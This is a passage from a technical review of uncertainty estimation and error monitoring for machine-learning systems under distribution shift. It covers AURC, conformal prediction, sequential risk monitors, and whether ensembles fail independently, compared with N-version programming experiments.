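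Any uncertainty threshold will miss some errors. Maganti points out that if the network confidently labels a thin vessel as background, no reviewer will be asked to look at it.

### Choosing a measure

AUROC can also mislead when researchers compare different models. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues explain that many uncertainty methods change the classifier, and therefore which errors the score has to detect. A method that makes the classifier worse may improve its AUROC if the added errors are easy to detect.

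If a model makes ten predictions and only the fifth most confident is wrong, four of the nine correct predictions have higher confidence than the error, so the AUROC is 0.44. If a second model makes the same error and also gets its three least confident predictions wrong, its AUROC is 0.92, although it makes four errors instead of one.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, a tester accepts only the most confident prediction, then the two most confident, and so on, calculates the error rate among the accepted predictions at each step, and averages these rates. Lower values are better. The first model scores 0.085 and the second 0.149, which correctly reflects the second model's extra errors. But AURC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For a particular system, the error rate at its actual threshold and the share of cases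 it accepts are more informative, and Jaeger and colleagues allow for such assessments.

In the ImageNet experiments, two evidential methods ranked errors considerably better than the others but were less accurate. Mucsányi and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared when they required the methods to have similar accuracy.

Much research on unfamiliar inputs instead measures how well a score separates shifted data from familiar data. Jaeger and colleagues object that this is only a stand-in for finding errors, because a detector scores well for flagging an unusual image that the classifier got right and for accepting a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. In the ImageNet tests, the distance-based detector was the best at recognising images with level-two corruption, yet it could not separate right from wrong answers on ordinary images. Its lead at level two was partly due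 to the researchers having tuned it on such images, and it vanished at level three.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on the same tasks and found that plain softmax confidence performed best overall. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods ranked errors on ordinary ImageNet images about as well as a standard network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of the standard network's. More elaborate scores have often improved the stated probabilities but have improved the ranking of errors very little.

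Splitting uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic score has not solved this either. The usual formula takes the average uncertainty of several predictions as the aleatoric score and their disagreement as the epistemic score. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between the two scores for all twelve methods that produce them. Using a related formula, they estimated that the data could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. An engineer who monitors both scores therefore gets mostly the same information from each.

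### Artificial and natural shifts

Artificial corruption is useful for testing because testers know the correct labels, control the severity of the corruption, and know what caused any change in the results. If confidence estimates fail under simple artificial blur, there is little reason to trust them when a real camera's images are blurred.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence, because blurring a photograph of a street does not add a new kind of vehicle, change how often pedestrians appear or alter what the annotators count as a pedestrian. Testers also usually give every type of corruption the same weight, whereas a car in a foggy region may meet one type for hours. A label such as "mild" need not correspond to anything in practice. Maganti's mild damage, slight noise and a small blur, lowered the Dice score by about 0.25.

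By comparison, the Dice score in Maganti's tests fell by only about 0.065 on two other collections of retinal photographs, one of them from children, with different cameras, patients and annotators. Under this natural shift, the confidence estimates identified wrong pixels almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the original collection and 0.846 and 0.835 on the others, and the ECE improved slightly. However, vessels usually cover only 10–15% of a retinal image, so averages over all pixels largely reflect the background.

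Results for object detection are less reassuring. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) tested three detectors on COCO-O, a collection of images that show everyday objects in bad weather and in forms such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos. It measured accuracy as mean average precision, which combines finding objects with locating and naming them correctly, and uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when the predicted probabilities are less decisive. The table gives the results with dropout; the rise in entropy is relative to ordinary photographs.

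| Detector | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: weather | Accuracy: tattoos | Entropy rise: weather | Entropy rise: tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.168 | 0.064 | 38% | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.413 | 0.156 | 9% | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.393 | 0.137 | 1% | 33% |

Entropy rose in every case, but sometimes by very little. In bad weather, RT-DETRx lost an eighth of its accuracy while its entropy barely rose. Müller and colleagues take the small increases in the two newer detectors as a sign of overconfidence. Some of the difference between detectors may come from how entropy was measured. For Faster R-CNN, they calculated the entropy of a single distribution over all classes, but for the other two they averaged a separate yes-or-no entropy for each class, so the percentages are not directly comparable between detectors.

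Even for a single detector, entropy was a poor guide to how much accuracy was lost. Faster R-CNN was less accurate on sketches than on handmade objects (0.059 against 0.102), but its entropy was lower on the sketches. Müller and colleagues measured calibration and the ranking of errors only on ordinary photographs, so their COCO-O results indicate that average entropy can reveal a change in the images, but not whether entropy identifies incorrect detections.

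Average entropy also leaves out objects that the detector misses, such as an overlooked pedestrian, because they produce no detections. Müller and colleagues discarded detections below a confidence threshold before calculating the average, and they note that the results are sensitive to this choice.

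## What can be known about errors without new labels?

In the tests of confidence under shift, researchers damaged images whose correct labels they already had. But a deployed system receives new inputs without labels. Nobody can work out the model's error rate from those inputs alone without assuming something about how inputs and labels are related.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Consider a model that classifies scans as healthy or diseased. After deployment, 30% of the scans come from a new scanner and show a faint shadow that never appeared in the training data. In world A, the shadow is a harmless artefact, and all these patients are healthy. In world B, it is an early sign of disease, and they all have the disease. The model classifies every scan with a shadow as healthy and correctly classifies 90% of the others.

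| Share of all scans | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scans, classified correctly | 63% | 63% |
| Scans with a shadow, classified correctly | 30% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 63% |

Both worlds produce the same scans equally often, so the model's confidence, distance scores, ensemble disagreement and any other quantity computed from the images are the same in both. Collecting more unlabelled scans would not help. Any accuracy estimate based on the images is also the same in both worlds, so it will be at least 15 points off in one of them.

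If the model is right on only some of the shadowed scans in world A, a share $c$, it is right on a share $1-c$ of them in world B, and the gap between the two accuracies shrinks to $0.3 \times |2c - 1|$. A detector could still flag the shadow as new, which may be reason enough to call a doctor, but it can't determine whether "healthy" is wrong. Determining that requires a correctly labelled scan with a shadow, or a physical measurement, such as a test on a tissue sample, whose result differs between the two worlds.

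### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled data

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this limit. Even if the engineer knows the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the original data exactly, and also knows the distribution of inputs in use, a method that has to work for any classifier can determine the accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $p(y \mid x)$ for the new data. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

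It follows that no method works for every kind of shift. Suppose half the patients in one city have a disease. A blood marker is present in 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and the model answers "ill" whenever it finds the marker, so it is wrong 20% of the time. In a second city, unlabelled data show that the share of patients with the marker is 36% instead of 60%. Two standard assumptions both fit this observation:

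| Assumption | What stays the same | Error rate in the second city |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | The risk of disease with and without the marker | 17% |
| Changed class frequencies (label shift) | How often the marker occurs in ill and in healthy people | 28% |

Under the second assumption, the disease has become rarer and now affects only 10% of patients. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. The engineer has to know from some other source which assumption is true.

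Estimates of accuracy can still be good when the shift is mild. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is wrong on 10% of the validation cases, the engineer sets the threshold so that 10% of those cases fall below it. If 25% of the unlabelled cases in deployment then fall below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 25%. On newly collected versions of the ImageNet test set, these estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for the model's average confidence after temperature scaling.

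The estimates were much worse when the test images showed new subtypes of the training classes. In a data set of non-living objects, the average difference was 10.3 points with familiar subtypes and 18.3 points with new ones. Other methods did even worse. New subtypes are a closer comparison for the shadowed scans than a fresh sample of ordinary photographs, because the training labels provide less information about how to classify them.

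### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A less ambitious aim is to flag unfamiliar inputs without estimating how many errors they cause. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if the performance gap between the learned detector and the best available one shrinks to zero as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

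A detector cannot learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if any combination of the two is possible, except in trivial cases. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either. Suppose a certain blurred image makes up 2% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the detector should flag this image only when more than a sixth of all inputs in deployment are unfamiliar. Training data that contain only familiar inputs can't be used to estimate that share.

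Fang and colleagues proved that, even without such overlap, the task remains unlearnable for a family of detectors that has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), can flag any given input, and has members that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. Roughly, unfamiliar data could lie anywhere outside the familiar data, and a detector of limited complexity cannot fit every such boundary. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance.

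Detecting unfamiliar data is more feasible when developers consider only a finite number of familiar data distributions. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best possible performance whatever unfamiliar data accompanies it. This condition is more plausible for photographs that look nothing like the training set than for a rare disease that resembles a common one. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect a universal detector.

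These results may overstate the difficulty in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the required sample size vary from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often work, but an engineer who does not know which case applies still can't tell in advance how much data is enough.

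### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled data collected before deployment to guarantee an error rate, but the model may output several possible labels instead of one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its most common form. For example, an engineer might have 99 labelled cases that were not used to train the model, and want the output to omit the correct label at most 10% of the time.

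1. The engineer gives each of the 99 calibration cases a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label.
2. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. In general, for $n$ cases and an error target $\alpha$, it is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and here $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.
3. For a new case, the system outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

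If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the output contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an image that the model rates 60% pedestrian, 30% cyclist and 10% road sign, the output is "pedestrian or cyclist".

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The score of the new case's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. (Ties can only raise this chance.) The guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality, even if the scores are random noise, although the output will then contain too many labels to be useful. The score can be any function of the input and the label, including a measure of how badly a prediction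 violates a physical law.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which the output always contains the correct label for 90% of people and never does for the other 10%. This satisfies the guarantee but is worthless to the second group. A car could also meet its target with output that is always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog. An engineer who can identify the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, but no method can guarantee 90% for every individual input without further assumptions.

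The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Low error targets also require more data. With 99 cases and a target of 0.5%, the threshold would be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the output has to include every label. For a target of one in 1,000, the engineer needs at least 999 calibration cases to get a usable threshold.

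### Reweighting for changed inputs

Distribution shift generally breaks exchangeability. If the engineer calibrated the scan classifier before the new scanner arrived, the 99 scores give no information about shadowed scans. In world B, the output could omit "diseased" for every shadowed scan.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee when only the inputs have changed. They weight each calibration score by how much more common its input has become:

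$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

The threshold then comes from the weighted distribution of scores, which also includes a weight for the new case. If 5% of the calibration cases were foggy and 50% of the cases in use are, each foggy case gets a weight of 10 and each clear case about 0.53.

A test of weighted conformal prediction used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary conformal prediction produced intervals meant to contain 90% of true values. They contained 90.2% on unshifted data but only 82.2% after the mix of inputs was changed. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data.

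Weighting makes the threshold less stable because it relies heavily on a few cases. A common measure of the effective number of cases is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the fog example, 1,000 calibration cases are worth only about 190.

The method also assumes that the distribution of labels for a given input has not changed. In the blood-marker example, this means assuming that the first row of the table is true. If the second row is true instead, the guarantee does not hold. Every input that can occur in use must also have been possible during calibration. A shadow that the old scanner never produced would need an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues had a similar problem with only five input features. One of their two estimation methods sometimes returned infinite weights, so they had to cap its probabilities. Images have thousands of dimensions,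 and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of these methods under shift to the difficulty of computing the weights.

### When a system's actions change its own data

When a robot acts on a calibrated model's outputs, its actions can invalidate the calibration guarantee. Suppose an engineer calibrates a robot's obstacle detector on images recorded as the robot drives around, then installs the calibrated detector. The robot now keeps a different distance from obstacles, so it takes new routes and sees chairs from angles that were rare in the calibration data. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) call this closed-loop distribution shift in *Perceive With Confidence*. Recalibrating on images from the new routes changes the robot's behaviour again.

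Their remedy is to calibrate on whole rooms instead of images. Each room's score is the smallest margin by which the detector's boxes must be enlarged to cover every obstacle from every position, so it does not depend on the route. If the new room is exchangeable with the calibration rooms, the conformal guarantee holds for any route through it. In practice, they check only a fixed sample of positions and assume the obstacles do not move.

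Dixit and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, with a permitted failure rate of 15%. Their method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, while a conformal method that averaged over positions enlarged them by only 0.02 metres. The robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the larger margin. With the smaller one, it overlooked an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The comparison is convincing, but three failures in 30 trials do not by themselves confirm the 15% limit, because they only rule out failure rates above about 24% at the usual 95% level.

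Other people and vehicles make the problem harder because they react. If a car starts leaving larger gaps, other drivers may cut in more often, as in the interactions studied in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025). One response is to change the driving policy in steps and widen the safety margin at each step. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds a term proportional to the size of the policy change, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset. Both need an upper limit on how much a policy change can affect the scores. Observations under the old policy cannot establish that limit without further assumptions, because they don't show how others will respond to the new policy.

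### Monitoring with some labelled outcomes

Labels collected while the model is in use remove the need for most of these assumptions. A hospital might ask a specialist to check a random sample of each day's scans, then stop using the model if its error rate has risen too far. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable because each test has, say, a 5% chance of a false alarm, so testing every day makes a false alarm almost certain eventually.

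Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced a sequential test for this purpose in 2022. It computes an upper bound $U_0$ on the model's original error rate and a lower bound $L_t$ on its average error rate since deployment. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, with a chosen probability. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. However long the monitor runs, the total probability of a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

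With few labels, the bounds are wide and alarms come late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) narrows the bounds by having a second model label the remaining cases. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled cases is 8% when measured against the second model's labels. On the cases with true labels, its error rate is 9% against the second model's labels and 12% against the true ones. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is $8 + 3 = 11\%$.

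This correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the second model is, so the limit on false alarms needs no assumption about that model's quality. The correction does need the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution. If specialists check only the scans that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

A second model adds little if it shares the deployed model's mistakes, because an error that both models make is counted as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues adjust how much the estimate relies on the second model according to how closely the errors inferred from its labels have matched the real ones. When they barely match, the method relies on the true labels instead. Shared errors therefore delay the alarm, but the guarantee still holds.

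The gains in the experiments were modest. They monitored an image classifier under gradually increasing noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step, and a language model that began to receive harder questions.

| Task | True average error crosses the limit | Alarm with second model | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
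| Question answering | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm in the image test. In the question-answering task, where a second model supplied labels, the average alarm came at step 450 with the strongest labelling model and at step 509 with the weakest. Both results allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms further.

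The guarantee covers false alarms, not missed or late ones. The monitor also tracks the average error since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a sudden failure after a long good record. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for 900 steps, then jumps to 25%, and the operator tolerates an average of 10%. The true average does not cross that limit for another 300 steps, and the alarm comes later than that. Zhang and colleagues designed their method for lasting deterioration and point to other tests for sudden changes. A car entering fog needs a warning within seconds, before anyone could label its images.

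### How many labels a low error rate requires

Labelled cases can also support a claim that errors are rare, but the number of cases grows quickly as the claim gets stronger. If a system's true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $N$ independent cases is $(1-p)^N$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

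For a rate below one in a million, this gives the three million error-free trials mentioned earlier, and for a rate below one in 1,000, it gives about 3,000. A formula in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) extends the calculation to tests with some failures. After $k$ failures in $N$ independent trials, the formula describes the probability of safe operation by a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$.

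| Errors found | Cases needed for "below 1 in 1,000" | Cases needed for "below 1 in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

Labelling three million cases at one minute each would take a specialist about 25 working years. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects three million images in 28 hours, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so the images provide far fewer than three million independent cases. The cases must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate. If fog makes up 5% of driving, a random sample needs about 60,000 cases to include 3,000 in fog. A change to the model or its surroundings can also make the old cases unrepresentative.

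## Do ensembles give an independent second opinion?

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. If all five networks in an ensemble detect a pedestrian, the detection looks more reliable than if only three do. Ensembles are a popular way to check a model, partly because training more networks is cheaper than adding a sensor. But disagreement can only expose errors that the members don't share, and networks trained on the same data make many of the same errors.

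### How a deep ensemble works

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the standard method for building ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. The engineer trains several copies of one network, typically five, each on the whole training set. The copies differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. They still end up with different final weights, because many sets of weights fit the training data.

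Older ensemble methods often trained each member on a random resample of the data, a technique called bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks perform worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually benefit from more data.

When the task is to predict a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, each member outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's prediction is the average mean $\mu_*$, with variance

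$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

The first term is the noise that the members expect, and the second is their disagreement. For classification, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$, and entropy $H$ takes the place of variance:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{average uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\left(H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]\right)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

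These two parts are the aleatoric and epistemic scores described earlier. The table shows the split, in bits, for two networks that each estimate the probability that an image contains a pedestrian.

| Probabilities from the two networks | Total | Average uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

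If there is a pedestrian in the third image, both networks are wrong and nothing in that row gives a warning.

Ensembles improve on their members. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the error rate from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Memory use and computing time grow in proportion to the number of members, and *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that going beyond ten brings little further benefit. In the corruption tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles were also among the best-calibrated methods on photographs.

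In another experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. Adding members raised the ensemble's uncertainty about the letters, as it should. But the members agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1. They made the same mistake because they had all learned the same digits.

### How shared errors cancel out

A short calculation shows how much error an ensemble can hide. Let $e_m$ be the error of member $m$ in predicting a number. Assume that each member's errors average zero and have variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $r$. The variance of the ensemble's error $\bar e$ is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

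$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

The engineer doesn't know the errors, but can calculate the spread of the members' predictions, which is their sample variance on a given input. The true value is the same for every member, so it cancels out of the differences between them. On average the spread is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{spread}] = \frac{M}{M-1}\left(s^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\right) = s^2(1-r).$$

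The two quantities move in opposite directions as the correlation rises. For five members:

| Correlation $r$ | Variance of the ensemble's error | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20s^2$ | $1.00s^2$ |
| 0.5 | $0.60s^2$ | $0.50s^2$ |
| 0.8 | $0.84s^2$ | $0.20s^2$ |
| 0.95 | $0.96s^2$ | $0.05s^2$ |

At a correlation of 0.8, the spread is less than a quarter of the ensemble's error variance. An engineer who treated the members as independent measurements would divide the spread by five and get $0.04s^2$, about a twentieth of the actual error variance. Adding members doesn't solve the problem, because even with infinitely many, the error variance would be $0.8s^2$ and the spread would be $0.2s^2$.

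A factor fitted to labelled data can correct the spread only while the correlation between members' errors stays the same. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members and a part of its own, and each part has a variance of 0.2 square metres in clear weather. Five members then have a spread of 0.2, and their mean has an error variance of 0.24, so the spread is a good guide. If fog raises the variance of the common part to 2.0 and leaves the other part unchanged, the error variance rises to 2.04 but the spread is still 0.2.

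The ensemble's total uncertainty also includes the variance that each member predicts, which may cover some of the error they share. But this variance is the members' own confidence estimate, and fog can distort it in all five at once.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before deep ensembles. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without contact with each other, and the system takes a majority vote on the programs' outputs. Engineers had long used redundant hardware this way, multiplying the failure rates of components that wear out separately to estimate how often they would fail together. Applying that calculation to programs assumes that they also fail independently.

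Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually wrong. They imagine a large population of programmers and define $\theta(x)$ as the share of them whose program would fail on input $x$. It is a measure of how difficult the input is. If the developer picks two programs at random, without letting one choice affect the other, each fails on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)$ and both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs $X$ that occur in use gives

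$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The excess is the variance of the difficulty, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence. In the earlier example of two cameras, fog is the second condition, and the difference in difficulty is much larger.

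The effect is large when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail. A program then fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote would need seventeen such programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if they failed independently.

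Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a majority vote of three programs fails on it 65% of the time, and a vote of five fails 68% of the time. As more programs are added, the failure rate approaches 100%.

The model fits deep ensembles unusually well because an engineer who trains networks from different random seeds draws them at random from one population. Programmers talk to each other and read the same textbooks, so their programs are less clearly independent draws. For a given data set and training method, $\theta(x)$ is the share of seeds that produce a wrong answer on $x$. Averaged over the choice of seeds, two members fail together at least as often as independence predicts. If the data contain a gap or a misleading cue, $\theta(x)$ may be close to 1 for the affected inputs.

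Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. For example, suppose programs made by method A fail on 1% of inputs by day and 5% at night, and programs made by method B do the reverse. If day and night are equally common, each program fails on 3% of inputs overall. Two programs made by method A both fail on 0.13% of inputs, but a program made by A and one made by B both fail on only 0.05%, less than the 0.09% expected under independence. To get this benefit, a developer needs a second method whose programs tend to fail on different inputs. If programs made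 by both methods fail more often in the same conditions, such as fog, the covariance is positive.

Both models describe averages over many possible programs, but Popov and Strigini (1998) point out in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* that a developer needs to know about one specific pair. By chance, two programs made by the same method may fail on entirely different inputs or on exactly the same ones.

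### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and did not allow them to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

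Knight and Leveson ran the 27 resulting programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would be expected to have joint failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. One program failed 71 times in the million tests, and two programs from the other university also failed on all 71 of those inputs.

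Some of the faults shared between programs came from misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not attribute these faults to the specification, which they had already revised after an earlier experiment. About half of the faults they found involved at least two programs.

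Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. The original paper already answers several objections:

- The programmers were students, most with less than a year's work experience. But the one with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the common mistakes.
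- The students might have had similar training. But their degrees ranged from mathematics to biology, and all the common faults examined at first involved both universities.
- The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that few projects can afford to duplicate a large system, so developers would probably duplicate only the small, critical parts.
- Random test cases might be unrealistic. They estimate that a million unusual radar events correspond to about twenty years of operation.

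The objection about size still partly stands, because large systems also have faults in the connections between their parts. Knight and Leveson limit their result to the program they tested and say other programs might behave differently.

Their results still imply a benefit from using several versions. A single program failed 702 times on average in the million tests. The counts of joint failures imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail about once, an improvement of more than 600-fold. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) similarly concludes that diversity clearly brings some gain in reliability, but that the size of the gain is hard to establish for a given system.

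Testing can't establish whether failures are independent when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical software requires. Observing joint failures directly would take too many tests.

### Is an ensemble more than one large network?

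Many researchers expected the members of a deep ensemble to agree on familiar data, where training constrains them, and to disagree elsewhere. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The members did disagree more on shifted images, but individual members were also less certain about them.

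To separate the two effects, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. If disagreement responded to unfamiliarity itself, it should still have been higher on the shifted images. The difference was at most a few percent, and often not statistically significant. In these tests, disagreement added almost no information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. This fits the strong correlation between the two scores that Mucsányi and colleagues later measured on ImageNet.

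Abe and colleagues also show a case in which exact Bayesian inference produces more disagreement on unfamiliar data than on familiar data at the same average uncertainty, so averaging over several possible models is not necessarily at fault. Training from different seeds evidently doesn't sample the possible models in the same way.

They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had nearly the same Brier score. The two improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on newly collected ones, about as high as between two ensembles, or two single networks, with equal performance. An ensemble also lost as much accuracy under shift as predicted for a single network that was equally accurate on familiar data.

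Ensembles of different architectures were also no more robust than their accuracy on familiar data would predict. Abe and colleagues tested this using 137 CIFAR-10 models from 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet models. They grouped the models by accuracy and combined four at random from each group.

This is consistent with the good results of ensembles in earlier tests, which compared them with single networks of the same size. Abe and colleagues agree that ensembles reliably improve a model, and that training a single network to perform as well can be difficult. Their results apply only to neural networks and may not extend to ensembles of simpler models. But if a larger network can reproduce most of what an ensemble does, a safety engineer has little reason to count the ensemble as more than one channel.

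### Agreement as an estimate of accuracy

Although agreement is a weak check on a single prediction, it can be a good guide to average accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) tested many neural networks and found that, on a range of data sets, their accuracy on shifted data was a nearly linear function of their accuracy on familiar data. On those data sets, the agreement between pairs of networks on shifted data was also a nearly linear function of their agreement on familiar data, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

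Agreement doesn't require labels, so an engineer can use it to find the line for accuracy:

1. Train several networks and record how often each pair agrees on familiar data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
2. Fit a line to these pairs of numbers.
3. Put each network's known accuracy on familiar data into the equation of the line to predict its accuracy in the new setting.

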